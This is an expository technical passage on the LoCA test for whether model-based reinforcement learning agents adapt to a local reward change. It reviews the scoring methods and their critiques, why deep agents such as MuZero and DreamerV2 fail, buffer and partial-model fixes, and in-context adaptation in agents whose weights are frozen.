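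Another experiment varied how far ahead the model predicted. A 1-step model predicts the next state from the current state and action. A 2-step model predicts where the agent will be after two steps, given only the current state and the first action, so its prediction depends on what the agent usually does second. A 5-step model's prediction depends on the agent's policy for the four steps after the first action. All three agents planned weakly, by updating only the current state's value. Their LoCA regrets, in thousands, were 1.68 with the 1-step model, 24.87 with the 2-step model and 34.77 with the 5-step model.

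In the corridor, for example, the agent walks toward T1 from everywhere after phase 1. If it considers one step toward T2, the 2-step model predicts that it will then step back to where it started, and the 5-step model predicts that it will end up three cells closer to T1. From the middle of the corridor, neither model predicts a path to T2, even if it predicted the agent's movements in task A perfectly. The SR agent fails for the same reason.

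However, the agent with the 5-step model did best when learning task B from scratch, with a regret of 34.51 thousand compared with 42.98 thousand for the 1-step model. Choosing an agent only by how fast it learned a single task would therefore have meant choosing the one that adapted worst.

### Relative gain

*The LoCA Regret* also measures how much an agent benefits from phases 1 and 2:

gain = regret from scratch / LoCA regret

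relative gain = gain of the agent / gain of Q-learning

Q-learning has no model, but it still has a gain of 68.25 / 39.52 = 1.73 because some of what it learned in phase 1, such as the way to T2 from nearby cells, remains correct in task B. Dividing an agent's gain by 1.73 gives its relative gain, which removes the benefit that a simple model-free agent also gets. Sarsa(0.95) has a gain of 2.02 and a relative gain of 1.17. A relative gain well above 1 suggests that the agent learned something in the first two phases that it could transfer to task B. The agent with the 5-step model has a relative gain of 0.57 because pretraining did not help it.

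Relative gain is a poor way to rank agents, though. Cutting the weak planner's learning rate to a tenth raised its relative gain from 3.45 to 26.27, while its LoCA regret got slightly worse. The ratio rose only because the agent learned much more slowly from scratch.

The ratio also depends on the values an agent starts with, since high initial estimates make it explore more. The team gave all the tabular agents similarly optimistic starting values. Matching starting values is hard for agents as different as MuZero and Sarsa, so for Mountain Car the team first trained both on a version of task A with shuffled actions. The usual left action did nothing, the usual neutral action pushed the car right, and the usual right action pushed it left. Both agents then began task B fully trained, but without useful knowledge of what the actions do in that task.

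### Objections to the score

In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of *The LoCA Regret*, reviewers liked the idea of measuring behavior separately from an agent's architecture, but one raised several objections to the top-terminal fraction.

Cumulative regret penalizes agents that adapt quickly but not perfectly. Suppose an agent reaches T2 in 90% of episodes from the first evaluation onward and never improves. Over 40 evaluations, its regret adds up to 0.1 × 1,000 × 40 = 4,000, more than twice that of the slower agent in the example above.

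It also ignores how many steps the agent takes within the time limit. T2 is 12 steps from the middle of the corridor, but an agent that wanders for 40 steps before reaching it gets full marks, while one that takes 41 gets none. In more complicated tasks, it may be unclear what counts as reaching the right end state.

The same reviewer pointed out that a long phase 2 hides slow learning. Value iteration with a tenth of the learning rate scored 0 because it had enough time to catch up. This result is by design, since the test is meant to separate planning from learning speed, but it means that a regret of 0 doesn't show how many visits to T1 the agent needed. The reviewer raised the paper's rating after reading the team's reply, but still held that the fraction cannot account for near-optimal behavior.

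Randomness in the environment can also make even a perfect agent's regret grow without end. If chance takes the agent to T1 in 5% of episodes and evaluations are 1,000 steps apart, each evaluation adds 50 to its regret.

### The 2022 version

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, kept the two tasks and the T1-zone but changed how experimenters evaluate the agent:

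- They compare the agent's average return with the average return of the best policy for the task.
- Evaluation episodes start anywhere in the environment.
- They evaluate the agent in every phase, including phase 2.
- They call an agent *adaptive* if it comes close to the best return in both phase 1 and phase 2, and non-adaptive if it does so only in phase 1. If it does not master phase 1, they give no verdict.

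Scoring by average return removes the sudden drop at the time limit, where two extra steps could turn a success into a failure. With γ = 0.97, an agent that reaches T2 in 12 steps earns a return of 1.43, one that takes 39 steps earns 0.63, and one that takes 41 steps earns 0.59. Both slow agents clearly fall short of the best policy. The comparison also works in random environments, because bad luck lowers the best policy's average too.

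Testing from starting positions throughout the environment reveals agents that have adapted only partly. For example, suppose an SR agent in the corridor has a table that assumes random steps left and right. This example ignores the one-way passage for simplicity. If T1 is worth 1 and T2 is worth 2, the agent heads for T2 from the middle, so it would pass the original evaluation, but it still heads for T1 from the 10 cells nearest T1.

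The requirement to master phase 1 also matters. An agent that always walked to T2, whatever the rewards, would look perfect in phase 2.

Phase 3 is now optional, but it helps explain a failure. If the agent still does badly after long training on the whole of task B, it may be unable to learn that task at all, or unable to respond to any change, for example because its learning rate or exploration decays over time. Neither problem has much to do with planning, and different settings may fix either one.

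### Why the size of the regret says little

Wan and colleagues also dropped the idea of measuring how far an agent is from ideal behavior. Almost any reinforcement learning agent can relearn in phase 3, when it can revisit the whole environment. How fast it relearns depends on its learning rate, its exploration, how well it represents the environment and any model it has. They therefore argue that a regret of 0 is informative, but that the size of a larger regret is weak evidence about model-based learning.

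The tabular results support them. The two model-free agents had regrets of 39.52 thousand and 14.92 thousand. Reducing Sarsa's learning rate raised its regret to 134.82 thousand. The weak planner with ten times the states had learned a model, but its regret of 15.67 thousand was slightly worse than ordinary Sarsa's.

The size of a regret can still be useful for comparing two agents that differ in only one component, but not for comparing unrelated agents. The agents with 1-step and 5-step models used the same learning rate and the same way of updating values, so the jump in regret from 1.68 to 34.77 is evidence about their models.

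The average return in phase 2 does not measure partial adaptation either, because an agent that has changed its policy can earn less than one that has not adapted at all. Wan and colleagues tested Sarsa and three model-based agents on the grid, with a 25% chance at each step that a random action replaced the chosen one. Only one model-based agent adapted. Sarsa did not adapt at all but had the second-highest return, because it kept walking to T1 and collecting the reward of 1. The other two model-based agents had changed their policies, but they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

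### What counts as close to the best return

The 2022 version has no single threshold for a yes-or-no verdict. When choosing settings for their agents, Wan and colleagues required 90% of the best return in phase 1 for Mountain Car. For Reacher, in which a two-part arm moves its tip onto a target, they required 80% in phases 1 and 3. A threshold near 50% would be useless because an agent that still goes to T1 in phase 2 earns about half of what it could get at T2, ignoring discounting and differences in distance.

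Whether an agent passes the test can also depend on when the experimenter measures its return. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) tested agents that saw an 8-by-8 grid as an image. Two agents with large replay buffers came close to the best return early in phase 2, then got steadily worse as transitions from the T1-zone displaced transitions from everywhere else. An experimenter who had stopped early would have called them adaptive. The 2022 definition requires an agent to reach near-optimal return "after sufficiently long training", and the safest reading is that its return must still be near-optimal at the end.

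The choice of settings also affects the result. For both environments, Wan and colleagues tried many settings and, among those that met the threshold, kept the one that did best in phase 2. This favors the agent, so a failure is more convincing than it would be with a single setting, but a pass is less convincing because the experimenter chose the settings by their results on the test itself.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, object to this kind of tuning in research on agents that keep learning throughout one long life, because settings chosen by looking at the whole life contain information that the agent could not have had. They also want agents to learn without resets to controlled starting positions. The LoCA setup needs resets to keep the agent in the T1-zone throughout phase 2. A pass therefore shows that an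 agent can apply a local change elsewhere, but not that it would keep doing so in an environment that never resets.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe the setup as an analytical tool, not a benchmark. It is designed to isolate one ability and make everything else easy, including exploration.

### Noisy rewards and a slippery zone

In principle, the two tasks could differ in their dynamics as well as in their rewards, since *The LoCA Regret* defines the problem for any local difference. Its experiments changed only a reward, and the reward was always exactly 4, 2, 1 or 0. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added two harder versions:

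| Version | Rewards | Dynamics in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LoCA | Fixed | Unchanged |
| LoCA1 | Drawn from a normal distribution around the usual values | Unchanged |
| LoCA2 | As in LoCA1 | The T1-zone is slippery, with a slip probability of 0.2 |

The noise makes the drop in T1's average reward slightly harder to detect. The noise's reported size is 0.5, and whether this is the standard deviation or the variance, the old and new averages are more than four standard deviations apart. An agent therefore needs only a few visits to notice the drop.

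Noise is a bigger problem for scoring, because it also affects the steps that normally give 0. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per step adds up to a standard deviation of about 3.2 in the undiscounted return of a 40-step episode. The average of 10 episodes is then off by about 1, which is as large as the difference between T1 and T2 in task B. Experimenters can avoid this by training the agent on noisy rewards and scoring it on the average rewards.

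LoCA2 changes the dynamics, but it does not separately test whether the agent uses that change. An agent in the zone eventually reaches T1 even if it slips, so slipping only makes T1 slightly less attractive. An agent that noticed the lower reward but ignored the slipping would still choose T2 almost everywhere. To test transition revaluation separately, the experimenter could keep T1's reward at 4 and make the last step toward it lead to a dead end without a reward. The agent would then have to use the new dynamics to choose T2.

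### A checklist for building a test

The published versions give an idea of the scale:

| Environment | Goals and T1-zone | Training steps in phases 1 and 2 | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with random moves (Wan and colleagues) | Opposite ends; the cells around T1 | 100,000 and 50,000 | 100 episodes every 500 steps |
| Mountain Car (Alver and colleagues) | T1 at the top of the hill, T2 at the bottom at low speed; the last stretch before the top | 1.5 million and 3 million | 10 episodes every 10,000 steps |
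| Grid seen as an image (Alver and colleagues) | Opposite corners; a 2-by-2 block around T1 | 300,000 and 1.5 million | 10 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Reacher with the PlaNet agent (Alver and colleagues) | Targets in opposite quarters; a circle around T1 | 300,000 and 200,000 | 5 episodes every 15,000 steps |

To build a new test, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. **Choose an environment that the agent can master.** If it cannot learn task A, the test gives no verdict. The environment can be simple, because the question is how the agent adapts.
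2. **Place the goals and set the discount factor.** Work out the best goal for every starting position in both tasks, and check that it switches for most of them.
3. **Close off the T1-zone.** In Mountain Car, the 2020 team made every action push the car toward the top once it was close to T1. Wan and colleagues describe a more general method, a piece of code around the environment that puts the agent back in its previous state whenever it steps out of the zone. This works only if the software can restore earlier states. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that games such as those on Atari, which restart from the beginning, would allow tests of this kind.
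4. **Find the best possible return for both tasks.** Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues estimated it by training a reliable agent on each task, with starting positions all over the environment, until it stopped improving.
5. **Run an agent that acts at random.** If it often ends up at T2, the test is too easy. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this concern about Mountain Car, where the car tends to roll toward the bottom of the valley anyway.
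6. **Fix the rules in advance.** Decide on the threshold, the length of each phase and the evaluations that count, such as the last five in phase 2. Choose the agent's settings without looking at phase 2, or repeat a successful run with new random seeds.
7. **Do not tell the agent that the task has changed.** Clearing its replay buffer at the start of phase 2 also gives this away, so report such a run separately.
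8. **Check that the agent has registered the new reward.** Its behavior inside the zone cannot show this, because going to T1 is the best choice there in both tasks. Look at the reward its model predicts at T1, or at its value estimates nearby.
9. **Freeze everything during evaluation.** The agent must not update its weights or add transitions to its replay buffer.
10. **Start the evaluation episodes outside the T1-zone, and cover the whole area.** An agent that starts inside the zone can only reach T1, so those episodes say nothing about adaptation. Wan and colleagues left them out in Reacher. In Mountain Car, both they and Alver and colleagues still used a small area between the goals, which can miss failures elsewhere.
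11. **Repeat phase 2 without the change.** With T1 still at 4, the agent should keep going to T1. If it starts going to T2, long training in the zone has disrupted its behavior, and the same disruption could explain an apparent pass.
12. **Add phase 3 if the agent fails.** If it cannot learn task B even with access to the whole environment, fix that problem before concluding anything about its planning.

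## Running the test on deep model-based agents and diagnosing failures

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers ran local-change tests on several deep agents that learn a world model. None passed in its standard form, even after mastering the original task. Deep Dyna, PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed mainly because of the data used to train their models, and all three passed once researchers changed how the agents stored and used that data.

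### MuZero on Mountain Car

MuZero learns to predict the reward and its next internal state from its current internal state and an action. Before each move, it uses these predictions to search a tree of possible action sequences. At the end of each branch, a learned value function estimates the remaining return.

*The LoCA Regret* tested MuZero with several settings on Mountain Car, where T1 is at the top of the hill and T2 at the bottom. These settings included the number of consecutive steps the model learned to predict and the amount of random noise at the start of each search, which makes the search consider actions the policy doesn't already favor. The table gives regrets in thousands.

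| Agent | Steps predicted | Search noise | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | – | – | 12.55 | 7.30 |
| MuZero | 3 | 0.1 | 20.86 | 5.93 |
| MuZero | 3 | 0.2 | 15.21 | 2.24 |
| MuZero | 3 | 0.4 | 19.42 | 4.35 |
| MuZero | 5 | 0.1 | 14.45 | 6.12 |
| MuZero | 5 | 0.2 | 12.16 | 2.46 |
| MuZero | 5 | 0.4 | 13.57 | 4.66 |

MuZero had a lower LoCA regret than Sarsa in every setting, but its regret never reached 0. Its lowest regret, 2.24, was more than five standard errors above 0. Doubling the number of search simulations per move from 50 to 100 changed little. Learning to predict five steps instead of three helped MuZero learn faster from scratch at every noise level, but it did not lower the LoCA regret.

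The noise made the biggest difference. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the LoCA regret by about 60%, but at 0.6 and above MuZero no longer learned the right policy. Perhaps the noise extended the search beyond the old route to T1. But LoCA regret is measured over training in phase 3, where noise also makes the agent explore more, so the lower regret does not necessarily mean that MuZero planned better.

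The team also tried PlaNet on a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions. PlaNet could not solve the task, probably because reaching a goal takes 80 to 120 steps, while the tasks it had succeeded on, such as Reacher, take 10 to 15. It therefore received no score.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher

Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and its successor, DreamerV2, on Reacher. Both agents see the arm as a 64-by-64-pixel image and learn a world model from sequences of images. PlaNet plans whenever it acts. It generates thousands of candidate action sequences, scores them with its model and refines the best ones. DreamerV2 plans in the background by training a policy and a value function on sequences that its model imagines.

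An episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and the agent collects a target's reward at every step when the arm's tip is on that target. Reaching a target does not end the episode, but the test works the same way because an arm that starts in the T1-zone cannot leave it.

The team ran each agent in two versions. One kept every transition in its replay buffer, while the other cleared its buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. Clearing the buffer gives the agent a hint that something has changed. Neither version adapted in phase 2, although the team tried 32 combinations of settings for DreamerV2 and 12 for PlaNet.

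The agents that kept their old data also did badly in phase 3, when they could explore the whole environment. They didn't reach 80% of the best return in any setting, and DreamerV2 was still stuck on the worse target after much longer training. The old data probably held them back, because DreamerV2 could learn the new task when it started with a cleared buffer.

### Reading a reward map

To find out why the agents failed, the researchers plotted the reward that each agent's model predicted at each position of the arm's tip. In task B, a correct plot shows a reward of 1 at T1, 2 at T2 and 0 everywhere else.

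DreamerV2's reward map was too high at T1 when the agent kept old data in its replay buffer. Clearing the buffer corrected the map at T1 but left it wrong everywhere else. PlaNet's maps looked similar. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a large and a small buffer. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 with the large buffer and about 1, the correct value, with the small one. However, with the small buffer, its predictions no longer reflected the reward at T2 at all.

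The overestimate comes from mixing old and new records. A network that minimizes its squared error learns roughly the average of the rewards in its data. If a share p of the records of T1 date from after the change, its prediction there is about

4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

The model predicts 2.5 when half the records are old and half are new. The prediction falls below T2's reward of 2 only when more than two thirds of the records are new. Until then, even a perfect planner using this model would choose T1. Wan and colleagues call this problem interference from the old task.

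The missing reward at T2 is an example of *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network uses the same weights to make predictions about many states, so training it on one part of the environment can overwrite what it learned about the rest. In phase 2, all new data comes from the T1-zone, and an agent with a small or cleared buffer has no T2 data left to train on. A perfect planner using this model would also choose T1, because the highest reward the model predicts is 1.

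A larger buffer keeps more outdated rewards, but a smaller one loses more useful records. To see whether some buffer size avoids both problems, the team tested a deep version of Dyna on Mountain Car with buffers of 300,000 and 3 million transitions. In some runs, half of each training batch came only from transitions with a reward. The agent did best with the large buffer and the extra rewarded transitions, but it still did not adapt. With longer training in phase 2, the model eventually forgot T2's reward completely.

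An ordinary benchmark may not reveal either problem. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that an agent can learn a single task quickly with a model that is accurate only along the agent's usual route. After a local change, the best route may run through places where the model has become unreliable.

### When the rewards are right but the values are not

An agent with a correct reward map can still fail if it doesn't propagate the new information to the states where it has to choose. In the grid experiment by Wan and colleagues, two agents learned the same kind of 1-step model and made one planning update per step. They differed only in which state's value they updated, and they performed similarly in phase 1. The agent that updated a state picked at random from the whole grid adapted to the change. The agent that updated only the state it was in, like the weak planner in the 2020 experiments,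 failed to adapt.

The failing agent earned less in phase 2 than Sarsa, which has no model. A corridor example shows how this can happen. Suppose γ is 0.97, T1 is at the left end, and the T1-zone covers the three cells next to it. After phase 1, the fourth cell from T1 has a value of 4 × 0.97³ = 3.65, the fifth has 3.54, and the sixth has 3.43. During phase 2, the value of the third cell, just inside the zone, falls to 0.97² = 0.94, while the values outside the zone stay the same.

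The experimenter now starts the agent in the fourth cell. Its model correctly predicts that a step left leads to a cell worth 0.94 and a step right to one worth 3.54, so it steps right. From the fifth cell, a step left leads to a cell worth 3.65 and a step right to one worth 3.43, so it steps left. It then moves back and forth between these two cells until the episode ends, because it doesn't update its values during evaluation. Sarsa, which doesn't look ahead, has stored a high value for stepping left from the fourth cell, so it walks into the zone and collects the reward of 1.

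The model-based agent thus earns nothing because it has combined a new value with old ones.

Wan and colleagues argue that a similar problem partly explains MuZero's result. When MuZero replays an old stretch of experience, it corrects a state's value toward the rewards of the next few steps plus an estimated value for the state it reached after them. For that later state, it uses the estimate its search produced at the time and saved in the buffer, whereas Q-learning would use its current estimate. All of MuZero's records from outside the T1-zone date from phase 1, so their saved estimates are still based on T1 being worth 4. Replaying these records, however often, does not correct the values outside the zone.

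This could also explain why more simulations did not help. Three actions give 243 possible five-step sequences, and a goal is 80 to 120 steps away. A search with 50 or 100 simulations will rarely reach a goal from the middle of the environment, so it relies on the outdated values.

*The LoCA Regret* suggests a different explanation, that parts of MuZero depend too much on its current policy. Neither team tested its explanation by changing MuZero. One could test the explanation based on saved estimates by recomputing those estimates with the current network before every replay.

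### When the model depends on the old policy

Another agent on the grid had a 2-step model. Like the agent that updated random states, it updated values all over the grid, but it did not adapt. Outside the T1-zone, its model still predicted that the agent's second step would be toward T1, as in the 2020 experiments.

More planning does not solve this problem, because every calculation uses the same misleading predictions. The remedy is a model that either predicts one step at a time for any action or takes the whole action sequence as input. An experimenter can detect the problem by choosing action sequences that the agent rarely takes, such as several steps toward T2, and comparing the model's predictions with the actual outcomes.

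### Finding the cause of a failure

Wan and colleagues identified these four causes of failure. An experimenter can tell them apart by checking the model's rewards, then its predictions of movement, then the agent's values. It also helps to run a much stronger planner on the agent's own model. If that planner chooses T2, the model is good enough and the fault is in how the agent uses it.

| Cause | Predicted reward at T1 after phase 2 | Predicted reward at T2 after phase 2 | Other signs |
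|---|---|---|---|
| Values change only where the agent is | Correct | Correct | A stronger planner with the same model chooses T2; values outside the T1-zone have not changed |
| The model depends on the old policy | Correct | Correct | A stronger planner also fails; predictions for unusual actions lead back to the old route |
| A large buffer contains outdated records | Too high | Correct | The prediction at T1 falls as the share of new records grows |
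| The model forgets after training with a small buffer | Correct | Wrong or missing | The prediction at T2 was correct after phase 1 and got worse during phase 2 |

An agent can have several of these problems at once, so fixing one may not be enough. Good behavior in phase 1 does not rule them out. On Mountain Car, linear Dyna, an older agent, reached near-optimal return in phase 1 even though some of its values were impossibly high. The team suspects that model-free learning kept the values accurate enough while the agent could visit the whole environment. In phase 2, that learning reached only the T1-zone, and the agent failed.

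### A linear version of Dyna that adapts

Wan and colleagues got a version of linear Dyna to pass the test by changing which states it used for planning. The agent represents the car's position and velocity with several overlapping grids of tiles. Each state activates one tile in each grid, so with five grids of 14 by 14 tiles, 5 of the 980 tiles are active. The agent calculates values and rewards by adding the weights of the active tiles. Learning about one state therefore affects only states that share a tile with it, which largely prevents forgetting.

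The original linear Dyna planned from made-up states with only a single active tile, and no real state looks like that. The new version, *adaptive linear Dyna*, plans from states it has visited. At each step, it does the following:

1. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward plus discounted value, or sometimes a random action.
2. It adds the active tiles of its current state to a *planning buffer*.
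3. It corrects its model for the action it took, using only the step it has just experienced.
4. It draws five states from the planning buffer and updates their values using the model.

For a state with active tiles x, the update in step 4 moves the value θ·x toward

max over a of [bₐ·x + γ θ·(Fₐx)]

Here θ holds the weights for values, bₐ holds the weights for the reward of action a, and Fₐ predicts the next state's tiles after that action.

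The planning buffer stores states but not what happened in them. Its contents don't become outdated when a reward changes, because the agent takes the reward from its current model each time it plans. The agent can therefore keep a very large buffer without causing interference.

The agent came close to the best return in phase 2 with no randomness and with a 30% or 50% chance that a random action replaced the chosen one, while Sarsa did not adapt. The agent needed a large planning buffer because states from the T1-zone soon filled a smaller one, and planning then no longer reached the rest of the environment. The best size was 4 million, enough for every state the agent visited in both phases.

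When the agent explored little, choosing random actions only 10% of the time, it did well in phase 2 but not in phase 1. In most of those runs, it had only learned to go to T2, so it didn't have to change anything when T2 became the better goal. Without the requirement to master phase 1, this would have counted as a pass.

The method works well for a state described by two numbers, but the number of tiles grows quickly with each additional number. An image from Reacher contains 12,288 numbers. Replacing the tiles with neural networks produced the deep Dyna agent that failed because of its buffer.

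### Forgetting only nearby records

When an ordinary replay buffer is full, it deletes its oldest record, wherever that record comes from. In phase 2, each new record from the T1-zone can therefore push out a useful one from somewhere else. In 2023, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues introduced a *local forgetting* buffer, which instead deletes the oldest record from the neighborhood of the new one.

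The agent first needs to know which states are close together. It collects data with random actions, 100,000 steps of it on Mountain Car, and trains a network f that turns each state into a list of numbers. For a state s, the next state s′ and a set of other states s̄ drawn at random, training minimizes

‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)²

The first term pulls consecutive states together. The second keeps the other states apart by pushing the sum of their squared distances from s toward a fixed number β. The distance between any two states is then

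d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = ‖f(sᵢ) − f(sⱼ)‖

After this training, the network stays fixed. Whenever the agent experiences a new transition, it updates the buffer in three steps:

1. It finds all stored transitions whose starting state is less than a set distance from the new one.
2. If their number has reached a set limit, it deletes the oldest of them.
3. It adds the new transition.

On Mountain Car, each neighborhood had a distance limit of 0.005 and held at most one transition. These neighborhoods are very small, since random states are typically about 0.28 away when β is 10 and each comparison uses 128 of them. One new visit replaces the old record of a place, and places the agent no longer visits keep theirs.

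Deep Dyna adapted with this buffer but not with ordinary ones. At the end of phase 2, the new buffer held about 30,000 transitions, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer, which kept everything the agent had experienced. A hand-written distance based on the car's position and velocity worked about as well as the learned one.

On the 8-by-8 grid with images, the buffer held about 25,600 transitions, or 100 for each of the 256 possible states. An ordinary buffer of the same size failed, so storing less does not alone explain the improvement. With a limit of 100, the agent must make about 67 new visits to T1 before the average stored reward drops below 2. Higher limits still improved performance in phase 2.

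The team also tried *reservoir sampling*, a common method for choosing which records to keep that tries to preserve an even sample of everything the agent has experienced. It failed on Mountain Car. Phase 1 lasted 1.5 million steps and phase 2 lasted 3 million, so by the end about a third of an even sample would still date from phase 1, including old rewards at T1, and the other two thirds would come from the T1-zone. Sampling evenly over time can therefore cause both interference and forgetting.

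PlaNet and DreamerV2 need whole sequences of transitions, so deleting single records would leave gaps. The modified agents therefore keep one buffer of full sequences and another of individual states, and apply local forgetting only to the states. When an agent deletes a state, it keeps the sequence but marks the reward at that point as missing, so the model no longer learns from that reward. Each training sequence starts at a state that is still in the state buffer. With this change, both agents came close to the best return in phase 2 on Reacher. DreamerV2 also did so on a harder version in which the targets moved between episodes.

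If the change affected the dynamics, marking only the reward as missing would not be enough, because the model would still learn from the old sequences where actions used to lead. The team tested only changes in reward and notes that the distances between states would also need updating if the dynamics changed. The method also depends on random actions reaching the whole relevant environment at the start. In the simplest implementation, the agent must compare each new state with every state in its buffer.

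### Separate models for separate regions

Even if no record is outdated, an agent that samples at random from a buffer full of T1 transitions will train its model mostly on T1. In 2024, Alver and colleagues addressed this problem and got agents to adapt faster by dividing the model instead of the buffer's neighborhoods. Their agents use *partial models*, each responsible for one part of the environment.

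The agent sets up its partial models in the following way:

1. It explores at random and trains a network that places states with similar rewards close together.
2. It sorts the states into clusters. In every run, this produced one cluster for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else.
3. It gives each cluster its own model and its own buffer, and it draws the same number of transitions from each buffer for training.
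4. It trains a classifier to recognize unfamiliar rewards, using made-up rewards as examples of what counts as unfamiliar.

When the classifier detects an unfamiliar reward, the agent identifies the state's cluster, deletes that cluster's old records, and retrains only that cluster's model. It still uses all the models to update its values, so the lower reward at T1 can affect choices everywhere.

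Three complete models needed about three times the memory and computing time of a regular agent, so the team built a version in which the clusters share one network and one buffer. Each cluster has its own list of records and its own final layers for predicting rewards. After a change, the agent retrains the affected cluster's reward layers and freezes the rest of the model. This version needed about as much memory and time as a regular agent.

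Both versions of deep Dyna adapted faster than deep Dyna with local forgetting on Mountain Car and the image grid. With the less resource-intensive version, PlaNet and Dreamer also adapted faster than with local forgetting on the standard Reacher task, and Dreamer also did so on the harder task with moving targets. Alver and colleagues cite all three generations of Dreamer but reuse the settings from the 2023 experiments on DreamerV2, so these results are not clear evidence about DreamerV3.

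The speed depends on detecting the change. A drop from 4 to 1 is easy to recognize because the agent has never received a reward of 1. If T1's reward fell to 2 instead, the classifier might treat it as familiar, since T2 already gives that reward. A slow decline could also be harder to notice than a sudden drop. The clusters also suit this test particularly well because its two goals have different rewards and everything else gives 0.

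The team reports similar results with noisy rewards and with the slippery T1-zone. The agent that uses less compute cannot learn that the zone has become slippery, because after the change it freezes the part of its model that predicts movement. It can still do well by responding only to the lower reward.

### Adapting to sudden changes without a local-change test

Other recent work studies how fast agents recover after a sudden change, but the agents keep training throughout the changed environment. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) does this with DreamerV3. The agent repeatedly predicts the next 15 steps and compares its predictions with what happens. If the error in its predicted observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, the agent starts retraining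 its model and policy.

They tested the agent on three robots:

- A simulated walking figure lost half the gear ratio in a random joint. It recovered within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, and ended with slightly less reward than before.
- A simulated four-legged robot kept only a third of the speed in one hind leg's motors. Its walk became stable again after about 5,000 steps on average, although the researchers also show a run that never recovered.
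- A model car moved from a simulation to a real track. Its driving became stable after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes. The researchers then put socks on its rear wheels to make them slip. Its reward dropped by about 20%, and it learned to drive a little more slowly.

These changes affect the robot almost everywhere it goes, and the robot retrains under the new conditions. The experiments therefore correspond to phase 3 of a LoCA test. They show that DreamerV3 can relearn quickly, but the robots never have to apply what they learned in one place in another. A local-change version could make one stretch of a track slippery and let the car drive only on that stretch. The experimenter would then check whether the car takes a different route from the starting line.

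The agent also retrains without any data from before the change. This makes sense for a damaged leg, because the old data comes from a body that worked differently. In a LoCA test, however, the agent would have data only from the T1-zone, and DreamerV2 failed under those conditions when Wan and colleagues cleared its buffer. Detection can also be difficult, because an alarm that averages over many measurements can miss a change that affects only one of them. The socks hardly changed the car's average prediction error, although the error for its turning speed rose sharply.

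In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) compared DreamerV2 with PPO, a model-free method, and with WorldCloner, an agent that learns its world model as a set of explicit rules. All three agents kept training in grid worlds after a sudden change. When a different key began to open a door, DreamerV2 adapted first. When lava that had been safe became harmful, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, and PPO never fully recovered.

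The agents' ranking changed when harmful lava became safe and opened a shorter route. WorldCloner adapted fastest and PPO also adapted, but DreamerV2 never found the shortcut. As in Sutton's shortcut maze, DreamerV2 may never have tried the new route, so we can't tell from this failure whether it would have used the shortcut if it had known about it.

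## Testing agents whose weights are frozen

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 kept training after the reward at T1 dropped, so whatever they learned about the drop went into their weights. Many networks never train again after release. A *frozen agent* has weights that no longer change, so it can adapt only through its memory, activations or prompt.

The unmodified LoCA setup therefore cannot test an agent whose weights are frozen, and its results describe a learning algorithm and a network together. To test how a frozen network responds to a change, the experimenter has to convey the change through the network's observations and then check whether its memory of the change affects its choices elsewhere.

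### Weights and memory

Suppose the food in room L of the maze drops from 10 to 1. An agent that adapts through its weights enters the room, stores the new reward and adjusts its weights in later training. An agent that adapts through memory receives the reward as an input, like an image or a sound. If it is a *recurrent network*, which passes part of its own activity from each step to the next, that input can still affect its choice at the junction many steps later. Its policy depends on the whole history of observations x, actions a and rewards r:

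aₜ ∼ π(· | x₀, a₀, r₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The function π stays the same, but a different history can produce a different action. A network that sees only the current observation cannot adapt this way, so it will fail every revaluation test if its weights are frozen. MuZero would also fail if its weights were frozen after phase 1, however well it searched, because its model would still predict a reward of 4 at T1. Neither failure would be evidence about whether the agent plans.

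A network has to learn how to use its memory. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks on long series of related tasks, a method they call deep meta-reinforcement learning. Each episode began with a new task and a blank memory. At every step, the network received its previous action and reward as inputs. An ordinary model-free method adjusted the weights across thousands of episodes, which favored networks that learned from their experience within each episode. The team then froze the weights, and the networks still improved during new tasks. DeepMind (2018) emphasized the same result when presenting later work on these agents as a theory of the brain's prefrontal cortex.

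Researchers now often call this kind of adaptation *in-context reinforcement learning*, especially when the agent is a transformer, a network that can take a record of the agent's recent steps as input.

What a frozen agent can learn from its memory depends on the tasks it trained on. Wang and colleagues showed this with two-armed slot machines. On some machines, the arms' chances of paying out always added up to 1, so a win on one arm suggested that the other was less likely to pay out. Networks trained on these machines used this link and did better on them than networks trained on machines with unrelated arms, but did worse than those networks when the arms were unrelated. A frozen agent may therefore adapt well to one kind of change and badly to another, so anyone who reports a test result should also report what the agent trained on.

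### The two-step task

Researchers have tested these networks with a task that psychologists designed for people. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw et al., 2011), 17 people made a series of two-step choices. They first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second stage with a probability of 0.7 (a common transition) and to the other symbol's second stage with a probability of 0.3 (a rare transition). There they chose between two more options, each of which paid money with a probability that drifted slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. The transition probabilities never changed.

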